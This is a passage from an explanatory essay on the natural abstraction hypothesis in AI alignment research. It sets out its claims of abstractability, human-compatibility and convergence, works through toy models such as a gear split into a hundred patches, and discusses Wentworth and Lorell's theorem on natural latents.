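# The three claims of the natural abstraction hypothesis: abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence

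## What the hypothesis says

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a few variables can summarise most parts of the physical world, that people use those summaries as concepts, and that many other kinds of mind would arrive at nearly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), stated it in April 2021. He wanted it tested because, if true, it would make alignment much simpler.

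Wentworth's *Anatomy of a Gear* considers a metal gear turning in a gearbox. Describing the motion of its n atoms takes 3n numbers, one per atom for each direction in space. Neighbouring atoms jostle one another, so their motions are correlated, but the correlation fades over a short distance. Knowing every atomic velocity in one patch therefore reveals almost nothing about the atoms on the far side, except that the average motion in the patch shows how fast the whole gear is turning. That speed helps predict the motion of every other patch and of the other gears, and for those predictions it can replace all 3n numbers. It isn't enough for every purpose, since the sound a solid object makes when struck depends on the vibrations of all its small parts.

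A gas in a sealed box behaves in a similar way, with time in place of space, and it illustrates the intuition behind the whole hypothesis. *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the molecules as billiard balls. Suppose a ball's starting position is 0.8776134..., with endlessly many digits. Collisions magnify small differences, so the ball's later position depends on digits further and further along. Nobody can measure all of them, so a forecast of the positions eventually becomes worthless. The total energy remains predictable because collisions leave it unchanged. *The Telephone Theorem*, another of Wentworth's essays, adds the number of molecules and the volume of the box to the quantities that still matter for long-term prediction. Even a superintelligence would have instruments of limited precision, so where the billiard-ball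 model fits the gas, it could do no better than track the same few quantities as a human physicist.

### Terms

An abstraction is a description of a system that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. A street map of New York leaves out the potholes, water mains and building fronts, but still shows the shortest way from Times Square to Central Park. In *Public Static*, Wentworth (2020) pointed out that this definition is too broad, because any piece of information perfectly answers some questions and could count as a good abstraction if those questions were chosen afterwards. He therefore fixed the questions in advance, by requiring an abstraction to keep all the information relevant to things far away.

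What a system's state tells an observer about distant parts of the world is its information at a distance. Write X for the full state of the system, Y for anything far off, and f(X) for the summary. The requirement is then

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

which means that for someone who has the summary, the remaining detail in X does nothing to change the odds on Y. "Far" can refer to space, to time or to the number of causal steps in between, as *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* allows. In an interview for a podcast on AI safety, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he described it with nested shells. Draw a surface around the system such that the inside can affect the outside only through that surface, then draw another around the first, and keep going. Far away means many shells out. This doesn't give a distance in metres, since one can pack the shells tightly or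 loosely, but it does give a meaning to "further and further".

The definition does not refer to an observer. Wentworth, replying to a reader's comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Update*, called information at a distance more a property of the universe than of the observer, like conservation of energy.

A summary is low-dimensional if it needs far fewer numbers than a full description of the system. On AXRP, Wentworth gave the example of his water bottle, which contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³). Six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, and describing a loose lid takes a few more.

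A learner is any system that forms a model of its environment, such as a person, an animal or a neural network, and its ontology is the set of concepts in which it models the world. Some of those concepts stand for latent variables, which are quantities the learner infers from its observations but does not observe directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses the temperature of a gas at equilibrium as an example. A learner can infer the temperature by measuring one small chunk of the gas, and any other chunk would give nearly the same answer. Two learners can make identical predictions about their observations while using quite different latent variables, so a claim that their ontologies agree needs a separate argument.

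### The three claims and how to test them

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary "much lower-dimensional than the system itself" can represent the information that is relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in day-to-day thought and language.
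- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures "learn and use approximately-the-same summaries".

Wentworth's wording has varied since. On the AXRP podcast, he started with convergence, offered human use as an obvious next guess, and ended with information at a distance, which he described as the source of most of the shared abstractions. In the 2021 post, he equates the summaries "exactly" with the objects and concepts that people typically use, but in slides hosted by the Topos Institute, he claims only "most human concepts". He has also left open which learners count. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked him about this, he replied that the mathematics did not address the question yet.

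Wentworth classed abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical, because it takes observation to find out whether our world has small summaries and whether people think in them. He considered convergence more mathematical. Ideally, theorems would establish which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments. He did not know exactly what those theorems should be, and he expected to need experiments to find out which ones to aim for.

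Each claim came with a type of experiment. For abstractability, a researcher runs a reasonably detailed low-level simulation of something realistic and checks whether the information at a distance is low-dimensional. For human-compatibility, the researcher runs the same kind of simulation and checks whether the information at a distance picks out things a person would recognise. For convergence, the researcher trains a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then searches inside the trained system for a model of those abstractions.

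The first two experiments run into a computational problem. They require working out what one part of the simulation reveals about another, and the direct method is to average over every noisy variable in between. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's programme, quotes his illustration of a wooden chair. A table of how the small patches of wood in one part depend on those in another grows exponentially with the number of patches. With two possible states per patch, 100 patches have about 10³⁰ combinations. The plan was therefore to look for faster algorithms first, then train learners on the simulated systems, and then alternate between experiments and theorems, using each to suggest the other.

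Wentworth imagined that the project would eventually produce a "thermometer for abstractions", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and writes them out in a standard form. The ultimate test would be to point it at the real world and see whether familiar human concepts came out. He set aside at least six months for the project. Almost two years later, Chan and colleagues could still find no major empirical test, which they considered a worrying sign for a hypothesis that its own author calls mainly empirical. A LessWrong reviewer of the 2021 post also complained that it did not make clear what would count as success or failure. The complaint applies most strongly to human-compatibility, because a person has to judge whether an output is "recognisable", and people easily recognise things once they know what they are supposed to see.

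### A gear in a hundred patches

The calculation that is hopeless for a chair takes only a few lines for a simple enough system, such as a gear. If we divide the gear into 100 patches and take one speed reading from each, every reading equals the gear's shared speed, S, plus noise from rattling in that patch. S and the noise terms are all independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so half the variance of any single reading comes from S and half from the noise. We want to know how much we can learn from the 100 readings about Y, the reading from one more patch far round the rim, which is also S plus its own independent noise of variance 1.

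Y is related to the measurements only through S, so they help predict Y only as far as they help estimate S. Their average is enough for that. When independent measurements have normal noise of known size, the sample mean is a sufficient statistic (the textbook case in *Normal–Normal Conjugacy for One Mean*), meaning that it contains all the information the measurements give about the unknown quantity. The differences between the individual readings and their average are pure noise, independent of both S and Y, so a learner can replace the hundred readings with their average and predict Y just as well.

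The accuracy of the estimate follows from a formula for the precision of S, where precision means one divided by the variance. As *The Normal Model* writes it, the precision after n readings is

1/τ² + n/σ²,

with τ² for the variance of the unknown quantity before any reading and σ² for the variance of the noise. Here that comes to 1 + 100 = 101, which leaves a variance of 1/101 in the shared speed, about one per cent of what it was. The effect on the distant patch is easy to follow. Before any readings, Y has variance 2, one unit from S and one from its own noise. A single reading brings this down to 1.5, and the average of all 100 brings it down to about 1.01. No quantity of further readings from other patches could push it below 1, because the last unit is noise that exists only in the distant patch.

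In this model, S is a latent variable and the average is an estimate of it. Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that he sometimes hedges about which of the two to call the natural abstraction. The distinction hardly matters here because the error variance is 1/101.

It also hardly matters which patches a learner reads. Any 50 of them leave a variance of 1/51 in S, so a learner who sees only the left half of the gear and one who sees only the right half will settle on nearly the same speed. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth (2022) took this as the mark of a good abstraction, one whose information can be learned and used in many places. One of his worked examples, a stick measured repeatedly, has the same mathematical form as the gear.

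The example's assumptions guarantee that a small summary exists. If the gear could flex, or if the noise in one patch were correlated with the noise in patches far away, the average would no longer contain everything worth knowing about Y. Abstractability is the claim that most physical systems are like this easy case, at least in that a few numbers are enough to summarize them.

### The 2023 redivision

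Chan and colleagues divided the hypothesis differently, after checking their understanding with Wentworth in person. They start from a background claim, numbered 0, that our universe allows good abstractions. For example, engineers can nearly always treat a computer chip as a logical circuit and ignore the electrons. They think nobody disputes some version of this claim.

The next claim, called the universality hypothesis, is that most cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions. It has four parts. Claim 1a is that a large class of learners all draw on the same fairly small set of information. One learner may track a gear's angle and speed and another its mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom inside it. Claim 1b is that the abstractions are roughly discrete, with no continuum of near-variants between them. Claim 1c is that general-purpose learners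 can acquire all of them. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of it but forms one after very few examples, and the same should hold for an advanced AI that meets something new to it. Claim 1d is that both people and machine-learning models belong to this class of learners. The hypothesis does not claim that people use every natural abstraction, and there may well be some that no human uses.

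The redundant information hypothesis is a separate proposal about how to describe natural abstractions mathematically. Claim 2a is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, which can be recovered from many different parts of a system. The speed of a gear is redundant in this sense, unlike the velocity of a single atom. Claim 2b gives candidate definitions of redundancy, one of which is a precursor to what Wentworth and Lorell now call natural latents. The last two claims are that most information about our universe is not redundant (2c), and that this is because physical interactions are local, and noise and chaos destroy most information as it travels from one place to another (2d).

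| Claim in the 2023 division | Content | Counterpart in Wentworth's 2021 division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The universe allows good abstractions | Abstractability, in a loose sense |
| 1a | Most learners draw on the same small stock of information | Convergence |
| 1b | The abstractions are roughly discrete | None |
| 1c | General-purpose learners can acquire all of them | Convergence |
| 1d | People and machine-learning models use them | Human-compatibility for people, convergence for models |
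| 2a, 2b | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, formally defined | None as a separate claim |
| 2c, 2d | Most information is not redundant, owing to locality, noise and chaos | Abstractability, in Wentworth's sense |

Abstractability appears twice because Wentworth meant something narrower by it than claim 0. He tied good summaries to information at a distance. Chan and colleagues cover that tie under 2d, while 2c is their more formal version of claim 0. In the 2021 wording, human-compatibility and convergence are both claims about "these summaries", the ones that hold information at a distance, so anyone who doubts that definition has to doubt all three claims as worded. Under the 2023 version, a sceptic can accept that people and machines come to share concepts while rejecting the proposed mathematics. Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that he had less confidence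 in 2b, the formal definitions of redundancy, than in most of the other claims.

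## How the three claims depend on one another, and their weak and strong versions

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* presents human-compatibility and convergence as claims about the summaries that abstractability describes. Read strictly, both claims therefore presuppose abstractability. If no physical system had such a summary, there would be nothing for people or machines to agree on.

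Abstractability is the claim that most physical systems have small summaries, while the other two claims require only that some do. If gases and gears had small summaries and almost nothing else did, abstractability would be false, but one could still ask whether people and other learners think about gases and gears in the same few variables.

A looser reading removes the presupposition. On this reading, a summary is any description that predicts distant things about as well as the best description of the same length, however much it leaves out. Abstractability is then the claim that short summaries leave out almost nothing. Human-compatibility is the claim that people's concepts are summaries, and convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners keep approximately the same ones. The last two claims can now be true or false even where no short summary is complete. This reading suits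 comparisons between people and AI models, because a researcher can compare their concepts without first working out everything a system reveals about the rest of the world.

Even on the loose reading, the claims are not fully independent. Convergence implies human-compatibility if people are among the learners that converge, because people then use the same summaries. Wentworth's phrase "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" does not specify whether people are included, and Chan and colleagues made the inclusion of people a separate claim (1d). Human-compatibility does not imply convergence, since we cannot infer the concepts of an octopus or a neural network from human concepts alone.

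The entailment also fails if convergence means only that learners agree. They could all agree on a description that predicts distant things badly, and people could use the same description.

### Altering the gear

For the gear with 100 patches, the average reading gives the shared speed S almost exactly. If people and all other learners keep that average, all three claims hold. Small changes to the example make one claim fail at a time.

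Suppose first that people keep the reading from patch 7 and ignore the other 99, while every other learner keeps the average. Patch 7 alone leaves half the variance in S unexplained, but it is still useful, since its correlation with the average is 0.71. If people call the gear fast whenever patch 7 runs above its usual speed, and machines apply the same rule to the average, they will agree about three times in four. But the average would give people a much better summary, so human-compatibility is false while the other two claims hold.

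Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose investigating whether two independently trained AI systems could converge on the same internal distinction even though no human concept adequately expresses it. They don't claim to have found a case. This possibility is more extreme than the patch 7 example, because the people who track patch 7 could adopt the average the same day somebody explained it to them.

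Abstractability fails if the patches no longer share a speed and each one moves independently, driving its own device far away. A learner with room for ten numbers can then predict ten devices but knows nothing about the other ninety, so no short summary comes close to being complete. Yet learners that are rewarded for predicting devices 1 to 10 will all keep readings 1 to 10. If people are among those learners, convergence and human-compatibility both hold in the loose sense. The agreement comes entirely from the rewards and not from the gear, because all of the about 17 trillion ways to choose ten readings out of a hundred are equally informative about the hundred devices as a whole.

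Each question about this gear is easy, since a single reading answers it, but the questions have nothing in common. In the original gear, one number helped with all of them. Soltanalian (2026), in *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, studies learners that must decide what to keep before they find out what they will have to predict. He proves that two sets of questions can require different amounts of stored information even if they match in how hard each question is and in how well they distinguish any two states of the world. The amount also depends on how the questions fit together. Whether a system has a small summary therefore depends partly on the range of distant things one might want to predict.

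*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, also separates the claim that the world supports small summaries from the claim that learners converge on them. It argues that agreement among similar learners does not show whether an abstraction comes from the structure of the world or from the pressures the learners share. One commenter replied that the essay had not made clear how these two explanations could differ, given that the important pressures are nearly universal: every learner needs to predict well and to save time and memory. The gear with independent patches shows one way they can differ. It also partly supports the commenter, because those two pressures alone would not lead learners to the same ten readings. The learners agree only because they also share a specific reward. If learners with very different rewards still kept the same ten readings, the explanation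 would have to lie in the gear or in how the learners were built.

Convergence can fail when a gear has two good summaries. Suppose every patch of the gear again has the same speed, and every patch also has the same temperature. Some distant things depend on the speed and others on the temperature, so these two numbers capture nearly everything worth knowing about the gear. A learner that can store only one number will keep the speed if it is rewarded for predicting the next gear, and the temperature if it is rewarded for predicting how warm the casing gets. If people can store both, abstractability and human-compatibility are true here, but convergence is false because learners can keep different numbers, even though they all choose from the same two.

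The table gives an example of each of the eight combinations, using the loose reading of the claims. The first four examples concern a river, whose level and temperature summarize a great deal of water in two numbers. The last four concern the night sky, where knowing one star's position barely helps in working out the next star's. The convergence column is about learners other than people.

| Abstractability | Human-compatibility | Convergence | Example |
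|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | People and several flood-forecasting programs all track the river's level. |
| True | False | True | The programs all track the level, while people judge the river by one eddy under the bridge. |
| True | True | False | People track level and temperature; one program tracks only the level and another only the temperature. |
| True | False | False | One program tracks the level and another the temperature, while people judge the river by the eddy. |
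| False | True | True | Sailors and spacecraft cameras all navigate by the same bright stars. |
| False | False | True | The cameras all use the same bright stars, while people know only the legends about the constellations. |
| False | True | False | Sailors use northern stars, one camera uses southern stars and another uses stars near the celestial equator. |
| False | False | False | The cameras use different stars, and people know only the legends. |

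If people belong to the class of learners that converge, the second and sixth rows are impossible. The strict reading also rules out the four examples about the sky, because in a world with no complete summaries, human-compatibility and convergence would have nothing to apply to. Applying both restrictions leaves three rows.

### Weak, middle and strong versions

One sceptic on LessWrong was frustrated that defenders of the hypothesis, when told that many systems do not seem to converge on the same abstractions, would say they obviously agreed. They would then move on to another part of the hypothesis without counting the admission as evidence against it. This happens easily because each claim has versions of very different strength.

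| Claim | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | Some systems have a short summary that captures part of their information at a distance. | Most systems have a short summary that captures a large part of it. | Most systems have a short summary that captures nearly all of it. |
| Human-compatibility | Many everyday concepts are summaries of this kind. | Most human concepts are. | The summaries are exactly the concepts people use. |
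| Convergence | Similar learners in similar settings arrive at the same summaries. | So do a wide variety of learners, if gradual selection shaped them and they share an environment. | So does any generally capable learner. |

The versions of abstractability differ in how many systems they cover and in how much loss they allow. A hybrid of the two gears shows why the loss matters. It keeps the shared speed, but each of 100 distant devices responds to the exact motion of its own patch, including the rattle. The devices then have a total variance of 200, and the average reading accounts for 101 of it, or 50.5 per cent. Each further number accounts for at most another 0.5 per cent, so capturing 90 per cent takes 80 numbers. One number is therefore an excellent summary if half the variance is enough, but no short summary captures nearly all of it. In the gear with independent patches, every number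 adds 1 per cent, so there is no natural place to stop.

The strength of the human-compatibility claim depends on its direction as well as on how many concepts it covers. In Wentworth's slides, the claim that "most human concepts" work this way leaves room for summaries that nobody uses and for some human concepts that summarise little. The strong version's "exactly" rules out both, so a single familiar concept that was not such a summary would refute it but barely weaken the weak version. The 2021 wording also concerns "day-to-day thought", which covers the concepts people use now rather than those they could learn. A useful summary that no one has yet thought of therefore counts against the strong version, even if people would grasp it immediately.

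The weak version of convergence is roughly the position of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, that agreement between learners can be real and useful but may disappear when their architecture or training changes. For the middle version, Chan and colleagues report that Wentworth's working answer to which learners count is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". These are systems with many interacting parts, shaped by small changes that were each kept because they improved performance. Evolution built brains this way, and neural network training also proceeds by small improvements.

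*Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 LessWrong essay, argues that for any abstraction there could be a learner whose senses prevent it from forming that abstraction. A person who has never seen snow is a mild case. To survive such examples, the strong version has to be about what capable learners would acquire if given the relevant experience. This makes it harder to test, because a defender can always attribute a disagreement to missing experience.

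Convergence can also be treated as a matter of degree. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, another LessWrong essay, proposes that a concept is more natural the more strongly learning algorithms favour it, with each algorithm weighted by how efficiently it learns about our universe. The three columns are then points on a continuous scale, chosen for convenience. A concept that ten thousand inefficient algorithms favour and one efficient algorithm does not could be very natural or not natural at all, depending on how much efficiency counts.

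Strong convergence implies that people would acquire the shared summaries, given the right experience, because people are generally capable learners. It does not imply that people's concepts are exactly these summaries, since they may have other concepts too. In the other direction, if everyone's concepts are exactly the same summaries, that is a case of weak convergence, because people are similar learners in similar settings.

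Strong convergence would also be evidence for abstractability. In the gear with independent patches, two learners whose rewards each depended on ten devices picked at random would keep the same ten readings about once in 17 trillion cases. Agreement that survived every change of reward could hardly come from the rewards, so it would point to something in the world or to a limitation that all capable learners share. Weak convergence is much weaker evidence, because similar learners might agree for reasons unrelated to the gear. Chan and colleagues found in 2023 that no theorem yet implied any version of the claim that different learners acquire the same abstractions.

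### Separate items or a continuum

Chan and colleagues illustrate discreteness, their claim 1b, with a gear that has both a speed and a temperature. One learner could track the two separately. Another might track only the combined quantity

a × speed + b × temperature

for some numbers a and b. Sliding a and b gradually produces an endless family of summaries, each of which keeps slightly different information. If discreteness is true, most learners use speed and temperature, and hardly any use the mixtures.

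The amount of information in a summary cannot explain such a preference. Suppose that speed and temperature are independent, choose units that give each a variance of 1, and pick weights a and b so that a² + b² = 1. A learner that knows only the mixture is left with a variance of 1 − a² in the speed and 1 − b² in the temperature. These always add up to 1, so every mixture removes the same total uncertainty. For example, pure speed leaves variances of 0 and 1, while the mixture with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 leaves 0.36 and 0.64.

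The pure quantities can still have an advantage because of what lies outside the gear. Suppose the next gear responds only to the speed and the casing only to the temperature. A learner with room for one number earns a share w of its reward for predicting the next gear and the rest for predicting the casing. Its average error is

w(1 − a²) + (1 − w)(1 − b²).

Since b² equals 1 − a², plotting this error against a² gives a straight line, so the error is lowest at one end. The best summary is pure speed when w is above one half and pure temperature when w is below it. Mixtures do as well only when w is exactly one half. So the rewards can change gradually from learner to learner while the best summary jumps from one quantity to the other, much as discreteness requires.

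This discreteness depends on the surroundings, however. Suppose the casing is replaced with a bearing whose wear depends equally on speed and temperature. If the learner's reward is split evenly between the next gear and the bearing, its best single number is about 0.92 × speed + 0.38 × temperature. If 60 per cent of the reward is for the next gear, the best number is about 0.96 × speed + 0.29 × temperature. A small change in the rewards now changes the summary slightly, so learners with slightly different rewards will have slightly different concepts. Discreteness is therefore partly a claim about the world, because it requires distant things to respond mostly to the same few quantities and seldom to arbitrary blends of them.

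A reader of Wentworth's 2021 post raised the same worry with a different comparison, compressing a picture of a dog by choosing the 100 colours that reproduce it with the least error. The reader asked whether concepts would shift continuously, as those colours would, with small changes in a learner's values, training or senses. Wentworth replied with a scatter plot of points in six clumps, arranged in two rows and three columns. Different clustering algorithms will draw slightly different boundaries, but they will find six clumps, or perhaps the two rows or the three columns, with no smooth series of answers in between. His version of discreteness thus allows a little blur around each abstraction, as long as neighbouring abstractions remain separate. Whether the world is more like the clumps or the colours of the dog is an empirical question.

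His main evidence comes from language. One person can work out what another means by a word after a few examples, which would be impossible if every arrangement of atoms were a candidate meaning. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about babies, who must have ruled out nearly all possible meanings before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share a short list of candidates, but weaker evidence for discreteness in general, because people also have very similar brains, which may exclude near-variants that another kind of learner would be just as likely to use.

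Chan and colleagues noted that the formal definitions pick out all of a system's redundant information at once and do not divide it into separate abstractions. In the gear, they would pick out speed and temperature together. But two different mixtures of speed and temperature contain exactly the same information, because anyone who knows both mixtures can solve for the original quantities. Redundancy alone therefore cannot explain why one would describe the gear by its speed and temperature rather than by the two mixtures.

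### A shared stock, and useful or unique abstractions

Discreteness does not imply that two learners use the same abstractions. Claim 1a in the 2023 division requires only that they draw on the same small stock, so it could be true of two learners with no abstraction in common. Suppose the stock contains 20 abstractions and each learner keeps five at random. Two learners will then share 1.25 abstractions on average, and about one pair in five will share none.

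Real learners don't choose abstractions at random. Many will learn an abstraction that is useful for many purposes, so the overlap should be larger than in this example. Chan and colleagues address the remaining differences in claim 1c, where they propose that a general-purpose learner can acquire any abstraction in the stock once it becomes relevant. They caution that larger systems may track things in more detail than a human mind can handle. Two learners can therefore agree at three levels: they may draw on the same stock, be able to learn each other's abstractions, or use the same ones. Showing that an AI model and a person draw on the same stock does not establish that either would understand the other.

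A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* drew a related distinction between a "useful" and a "unique" abstraction hypothesis. The useful hypothesis is that small summaries are good enough for broad classes of predictions. For example, a handful of variables predict how fast a sled will slide. The unique hypothesis is that each phenomenon has only one natural summary, or one natural scientific theory. The commenter accepted the first and rejected the second, arguing that different languages, cultures and schools of science use different abstractions even though people's brains are almost identical.

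That argument is not conclusive. The two schools may be tracking different items from the same stock, as an engineer interested in speed and one interested in heat would with our gear, or one school may be wrong. Disagreement refutes uniqueness only if both schools have equally good summaries for the same set of predictions and neither can derive the other's summary from its own. The mixtures illustrate such a case. If a learner could keep only one number, and its reward were split exactly evenly between predicting the next gear and predicting the casing, it could do equally well with the speed, the temperature or any mixture of them, and no one could calculate the speed from the temperature.

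The commenter remained optimistic about AI even without uniqueness. If there are not too many useful abstractions, an AI system that learned a great many of them would probably learn the human ones too. Researchers would then need a way to find the human ones among the rest, and how well that works depends on discreteness. Finding "speed" in a list of a thousand separate candidates is manageable, but there would be no such list to search if the candidates were an endless range of near-speeds.

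### The same information in an unusable form

Even if two learners have the same abstraction, in the sense that each one's version determines the other's, translating between the versions may be impossible in practice. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a function that gives every input a different output and is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse.

Suppose two learners record the speed setting of a gear with ten settings. Ann records the setting n directly, while Ben records the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by 11, so settings 1 to 10 become 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. Each setting has its own code, so both records contain the same information about the speed, about 3.3 bits if the settings are equally likely. With ten settings, Ann can reverse Ben's code by writing out the table. But if we replace 11 with a suitable prime number hundreds of digits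 long, and 2 with a suitable base, the table becomes far too large to write. Ann can still calculate Ben's code from her own record quickly, but cryptographers have long relied on ordinary computers being unable to do the reverse calculation at that size. She would then be unable to use Ben's record, even though it contains all the information she wants.

This limits what the main theorem about natural latents can guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell consider two learners who make the same predictions about two parts of a system. Each learner has a latent variable, and the parts are independent given that variable. If the first learner's variable can also be recovered from either part alone, it is a natural latent, and it is a function of the second learner's variable. If both learners have natural latents, each latent determines the other. But the theorem shows only that a function exists, and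 the function may be impractical to compute. A scrambled speed also meets both conditions, since anyone who can work out the speed from one part of the gear can then scramble it, and the parts are as independent given the scrambled speed as given the speed itself. A reviewer of Chan and colleagues' essay made a similar distinction between learners who come to believe in the same world and learners who express those beliefs in the same form.

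Chan and colleagues offer the permutation as an extreme case. One reason to expect it to be rare is that Ben also has to predict the next gear from his record, and the code makes this harder unless he holds a key that makes it easy to reverse. A learner under pressure to predict quickly would tend to store the speed in a form it can use. Milder obstacles are more plausible. For example, a neural network could spread the speed over thousands of internal numbers in a way that suits its own calculations, and an outsider could translate them only with a lot of work.

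Standard information theory does not capture these differences, because it sets no limit on the observer's computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that does, called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. One of its examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computation would only need to simulate every cell, but a limited observer does better to learn the kinds of moving objects that emerge and how they behave. Two capable learners could therefore watch the same grid and keep different abstractions because one had a much larger computer. If so, the strong version of convergence needs a condition on computing power as well as on experience.

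## The view that the world fixes which concepts learners use

Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell think that the concepts a capable learner will use depend much more on the world than on how the learner is built. A learner with almost any demanding goal has to predict or influence things far away. Only a few variables connect it to those things, and a learner that ignores them either needs an enormous amount of computation or makes mistakes. Learners with little else in common should therefore end up with the same concepts.

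### From few variables to shared concepts

Most of the detail in any part of the world has no effect far away. According to Wentworth's telephone theorem, which is one version of this premise, information survives a long chain of interactions only if nearly every link conserves it almost perfectly. In the 2022 AXRP interview with Filan, Wentworth applied the idea to action as well as prediction. An agent that rearranged only a one-centimetre cube around itself would hardly matter to anyone, so the interesting agents are those that change things at a distance. Their influence has to travel through the same few variables as the information does. Making one patch of a gear rattle harder causes a disturbance that dies out inside the metal, whereas changing the speed the gears share affects every gear downstream. An agent that wants the last gear to run faster and an agent that wants it to stop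 both have to act through that speed.

Even an agent with peculiar goals would use ordinary concepts to achieve them. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, its author, Alfred Harwood, asked about an agent that only wants particular atoms in particular places. Wentworth agreed that such an agent would still use natural abstractions to put them there. For example, to move one marked atom on the far side of a gear, it would first have to find the gear, stop it and build a very fine instrument, and it could hardly plan those steps atom by atom.

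However, different variables can travel in different directions. Filan imagined a house with two antennas, one beaming out an episode of *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth replied that the episode is a natural abstraction only within the cone of air that the signal crosses. Two learners on opposite sides of the house would have good reason to form different concepts of what it sends out. The world can fix a shared set of concepts only for learners with access to the same parts of it.

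Wentworth explained to Harwood why a learner should use these variables rather than some other description by comparing its three options. It can do without abstractions and reason at a lower level, as in a full quantum simulation, which gives correct answers but might take exponentially more computation or data. It can use an abstraction that does not match the world, which takes little computation or data but leads to wrong predictions and poor decisions. Or it can use natural abstractions, and Wentworth claims that all reasoning that is both efficient and correct uses them.

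The gear with 100 patches shows how strongly the world can narrow the choice of concepts. The average predicts a distant patch as well as all 100 readings do, leaving a variance of 1.01. The reading from patch 7 takes the same amount of storage but leaves a variance of 1.5. If a learner stores any single weighted sum of the readings, the squared correlation between that sum and the average is 1.01 × (2 − v), where v is the variance that remains in the distant patch. A sum that reduces v to 1.05 must therefore have a correlation of about 0.98 with the average. This formula doesn't depend on the learner, so any two learners that predict this well from one weighted sum have nearly the same summary, whatever they are made of.

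This result depends on the gear having a single shared speed, and the general argument has the same weakness. If "natural abstraction" meant any description that lets a learner reason correctly with little computation, the conclusion would be true by definition. It is informative only if a researcher can identify the natural abstractions from the system alone and then check whether successful learners use them. Wentworth also claims that natural abstractions form a discrete set. This adds content to the conclusion, since learners could otherwise use endlessly many slight variants to reason correctly with little computation.

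The argument so far allows two learners with different jobs to use different natural abstractions. Wentworth argues that a fully general and capable learner needs to be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment, although it may learn some only when it needs them. Such learners must therefore have most of their abstractions in common, as long as the list is finite and nothing outside it could serve the same purpose. If there are 20, as in the earlier example, two learners with five each may have none in common, but two with 18 each must share at least 16.

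One of Harwood's commenters added that learners with different goals become part of each other's environment. Suppose one learner controls the gear's speed and another its temperature. If the first needs to anticipate what the second will do, it has to learn about temperature too, even though its own goal concerns only speed. This pushes learners towards each other's concepts, but only where one affects the other's success.

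### What would count against the hypothesis

Harwood asked in an essay which disagreements between learners would refute the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that a lack of convergence among learners with different goals, constraints or selection pressures was "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" it. He added that this applies only if the goals, pressures and environment together encourage fairly general-purpose capabilities and the learners achieve them.

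| Finding | Would it count against the hypothesis? |
|---|---|
| Capable, general-purpose learners in the same environment use different abstractions because their goals or constraints differ. | Yes. |
| Learners shaped by different environments use different abstractions. | No, or hardly at all. |
| Weak learners with different senses use different abstractions. | No. Wentworth expects convergence between learners with very different senses to require relatively high capability. |
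| A narrow learner lacks an abstraction that others have. | No, because it may need only some of them. |
| Learners use a continuum of slightly different abstractions. | Yes, even if the learners are narrow, because the hypothesis predicts a discrete set. |

Wentworth points out that people cannot see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but found all of them useful abstractions as human capabilities grew. Another commenter mentioned Tadoma, a method by which deafblind people follow speech by touching the speaker's face. These cases show that lacking a sense does not necessarily prevent a learner from forming a concept. They are limited evidence about minds in general, because every learner in them has a human brain, and many deafblind people had help from teachers who could already see and hear.

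The conditions exclude the earlier case of two learners that could each store only one number, where one kept the gear's speed and the other its temperature. Wentworth can reply that both learners are narrow. Their disagreement would count against the view if both did well at a wide range of tasks involving the gearbox and one of them had never acquired anything equivalent to speed.

These conditions are reasonable, but they make it easy for a defender to explain away counterexamples. A defender could dismiss an awkward case by deciding afterwards that one of the learners was not general enough. A fair test would have to measure capability separately, for instance by fixing a broad set of tasks before anyone examines the learners' concepts. A defender could also argue that the learners did not share an environment. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay on Wentworth and Lorell's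 work, points out that language models have mostly observed text written by people, not the physical world. A mismatch between their concepts and ours might therefore reflect only this difference in environment.

### The translation theorem

The main formal support for the view is the theorem about natural latents in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The paper shows when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's without knowing which latent Bob has chosen.

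The answer depends on two properties. A latent Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

For example, the bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls, because someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second set from the first. A latent is redundant if either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

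In a photograph of a bicycle, the colour of the frame is redundant because many small patches of the frame each show it. A natural latent is redundant in this way across the parts of a system, and it also mediates between them, meaning that the parts are approximately independent once the latent is known.

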